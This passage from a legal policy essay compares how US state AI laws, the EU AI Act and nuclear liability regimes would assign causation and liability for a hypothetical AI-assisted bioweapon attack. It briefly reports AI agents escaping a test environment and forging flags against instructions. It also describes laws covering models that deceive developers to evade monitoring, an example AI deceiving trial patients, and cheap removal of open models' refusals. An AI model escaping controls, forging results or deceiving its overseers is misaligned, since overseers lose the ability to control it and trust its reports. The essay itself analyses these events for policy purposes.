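None of the three laws defines "materially contribute". In the 1956 British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a steelworker had breathed harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that source had contributed more than negligibly to his lung disease, although nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without it. If American courts read the AI laws this way, the standard will be easy to meet. But California's standard jury instructions include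 an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A court that applied this rule to SB 53 would bring back the but-for test and its problem with redundant causes.

### One weapon under each law

Suppose that in 2028 six people with some scientific training make a biological weapon with help from a frontier model. They start from published papers. The model explains the papers, works out why the group's experiments fail, and operates a free protein-design program that none of the six could use. They release the weapon and 120 people die. The table shows how the answer changes if the model gave only some of this help.

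| Law | Model only repeated a published method | Model combined papers and corrected mistakes | Model only ran the design program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Excluded if an ordinary person could have found the method | Probably covered | Disputable |
| Original RAISE Act (replaced) | Covered only if a substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable | Probably covered, on the same conditions | Probably covered, on the same conditions |
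| SB 53, current RAISE Act and SB 315 | Excluded | Covered if the help was expert-level | Covered if the help was expert-level |
| EU rules on serious incidents | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered |

In the first column, the answer depends on what counts as public. The three current state laws exclude information that people can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. In effect, the states have chosen a baseline without general-purpose AI, unlike several companies. SB 1047 ruled out only models large enough for the bill to cover as alternative sources, so a smaller model that gave the same answer might have counted.

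SB 1047 was also stricter than SB 53 because its exception applied only to information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person", a condition that SB 53 lacks. The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* claimed that SB 1047 excluded any information that was already public, but a commenter replied that a developer could have been liable for repeating public information that an ordinary person could not have reached. A method in an obscure specialist journal might be an example.

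The words "substantially similar form" matter most in the second column. If the group used 40 papers, each step might appear in one of them, but no paper might give the steps in order or explain why this group kept failing. The developer would argue that every fact was already public, and the state would reply that nothing in the papers resembled the model's answer. The state seems to have the better argument, because the exception depends on the form of the information as well as its content.

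The design program raises a different problem. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion adds almost nothing, since such harm would fall outside the definition anyway. SB 1047's exclusion instead depended on whether the model contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm. The program could already design the protein, so a developer could have argued that the model gave the program no new ability. The opposing argument is that nobody in the group could operate the program, so they could not have used it to cause harm until the model ran it for them.

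The program's maker has no duties under any of these state laws, because a specialised program is not a foundation model. Even if the weapon needed both tools, the laws regulate only one tool's developer.

The condition that help be "expert-level" can also exclude a necessary cause. If the group had been complete beginners who needed only the help a good student could give, the but-for test would count the model as a cause, but the weapons clause might not apply. Whether the laws apply also depends on the amount of harm. With 80 deaths and no other serious injuries, the original RAISE Act would have applied only if damage reached $1 billion. With 40 deaths, none of the three current laws would apply unless damage exceeded $1 billion. If a model helped 30 groups kill ten people each, it would contribute to 300 deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

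Even when a harm fits the definition, the developer is not automatically liable. The states can fine a large developer for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. In California, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. A developer that followed all the rules could contribute to 120 deaths and owe no penalty under these laws. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, but New York expressly lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

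### Europe's moving definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread widely. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. If training the model in the invented case took 5 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have duties under the Act but not under the state laws.

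If the word "specific" is read narrowly, a risk is not systemic if weaker models or ordinary tools also create it. Help with a known pathogen might then fall outside the definition once cheap models could provide it, even though more people could get that help. If the word is read broadly, a risk can be systemic as long as it arises from what advanced models can do, whether or not other tools can do the same.

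The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, mostly settles the question for companies that sign it. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so the model in the invented case would qualify even if the group could eventually have managed without it. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that hasn't signed must show another way that it complies with the Act, and could argue for the narrow reading.

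The Act's rules on serious incidents are broader. An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain other harms. There is no exception for public information and no minimum of 50 victims. Signatories of the Code must report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, even if they have only a reasonable suspicion of a causal link. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but these deadlines apply only to incidents that fit the states' much narrower definitions.

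European victims will also be able to sue under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a court may presume that a defect caused the damage if the technical evidence is too complex for the victim to prove it. A manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else contributed to the damage. Victims of the hypothetical attack would still have to prove that the model was defective. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

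### No large case yet

By October 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have applied any of these standards to a large-scale harm, though courts had considered injuries to individuals. Renee Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* describes a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and another over a ten-year-old who died attempting a challenge that TikTok had recommended. Judges used to dismiss most such claims early, on the grounds that the law protects online platforms, that an algorithm's output is speech, or that an algorithm is not a product. Henson finds that judges increasingly let these cases continue, but those rulings do not decide whether the algorithm caused the death.

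The break-in at Hugging Face would be a difficult first test for SB 53. Most of the law's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which is known to have occurred. One category doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and forged flags, but the company could argue that escaping is not deception, or that a hacking test is designed to bring out this kind of behaviour. The second argument looks weak, because the agents were told to use only the weakness they were given.

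The public might not learn how a regulator resolved such a case. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### How nuclear law names the payer

Nuclear law avoids much of this argument through a rule called channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was careless, and victims cannot sue anyone else. If a supplier's faulty valve causes the accident, the operator still pays. It can recover the money only from a supplier whose contract provides for this, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The operator is not liable for accidents caused by war, but it is liable for those caused by terrorism.

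The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and countries may limit what it owes. The latest version of the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, sets the minimum liability for a power plant at €700 million. Because only the operator is liable, suppliers do not each need insurance against the same accident, and victims have only one party to pursue. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, thousands of people sued General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba, which had supplied reactors there. Japanese courts rejected the claims because Japan's law makes the operator alone liable.

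The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the plant operator's insurance covers anyone who is liable. Each site has $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge, for a total of around $16 billion. Above that, liability ends and Congress decides whether to provide more. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants.

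Channelling determines who pays, but claimants still have to prove that the accident caused their harm. In 1996 a federal judge rejected health claims from people living near the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor had partly melted down in 1979, because they had not shown that they received enough radiation to cause their illnesses.

### Proposals for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability system for AI modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be liable up to a limit, even if they were not at fault, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have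 done. He also argues that compulsory insurance would counter the "winner's curse", in which the developer that most underestimates a danger is the most willing to go ahead.

In the invented case, the model's developer would pay even if the DNA company had failed to screen the order. Victims would get compensation faster than if they had to sue several companies that blamed each other. But a nuclear operator chooses its suppliers and can demand safe parts, whereas an AI developer has no contract with the DNA company. If the DNA company could have prevented the attack for $1 million and the developer only for $50 million, exclusive liability would put the cost on the wrong business. Separate screening laws could correct this, so channelling liability to one business works best where other rules already bind the other contributors.

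Deciding which catastrophes count as AI occurrences is a more basic difficulty. A nuclear accident has a physical marker, the release of radiation from an identifiable plant. If the rule for AI covered every attack in which a model played some part, a developer could owe billions even if its chatbot had only corrected an attacker's spelling. Limiting the rule to attacks to which the model materially contributed would return the parties to arguing about how much it contributed compared with published papers and design programs. Channelling can settle how contributors divide the costs, but in AI cases someone must first attribute the harm to AI.

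Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely on ordinary courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable, as people who use explosives are. He would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial uses deception to recruit patients, some of whom are harmed, and so shows a dangerous disposition before it is able to do much worse.

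Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an amount no court could collect afterwards. The expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. Punitive damages of $20 billion for the smaller accident would give the developer an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected loss it had imposed on everyone else.

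But if the smaller accident did $200 million of damage, the punitive award would be 100 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. The method also depends on the smaller accident happening first, so a system that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe would never trigger the payment.

### Open weights and uninsurable losses

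Liability is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Their developers cannot see what users do with them, cannot recall them, and may earn nothing from them. Strict liability could therefore stop companies from releasing capable models openly. People who think those models are dangerous may welcome that, but it would also remove tools that researchers use to study AI safety.

Users can also alter an open model, so a law has to specify when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did that became the developer of a new model. This fixed rule for attribution was easy to apply, but it didn't depend on what a modification did, even though a cheap one can remove a model's refusals.

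The largest catastrophes would also cause more damage than anybody could pay for. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent the disaster. A legal limit on liability weakens that incentive further, which is why critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its limit a subsidy. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that governments charge developers for such risks before any catastrophe happens. Experts would estimate each developer's risk, and a scoring method would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The fees could help pay for safety research, but they would depend on expert estimates of AI risk, which differ enormously.

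Some private insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while other firms have started selling cover specifically for it. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Armilla, by contrast, launched a policy for failures of AI products, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits. Henson expects demand for specialised cover to grow, because ordinary policies often exclude emotional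 harm and define the events they cover narrowly.

Many insurers worry most about one fault causing losses for thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI error that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at the same time. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would be less than a third of the state laws' property damage threshold for a catastrophe.
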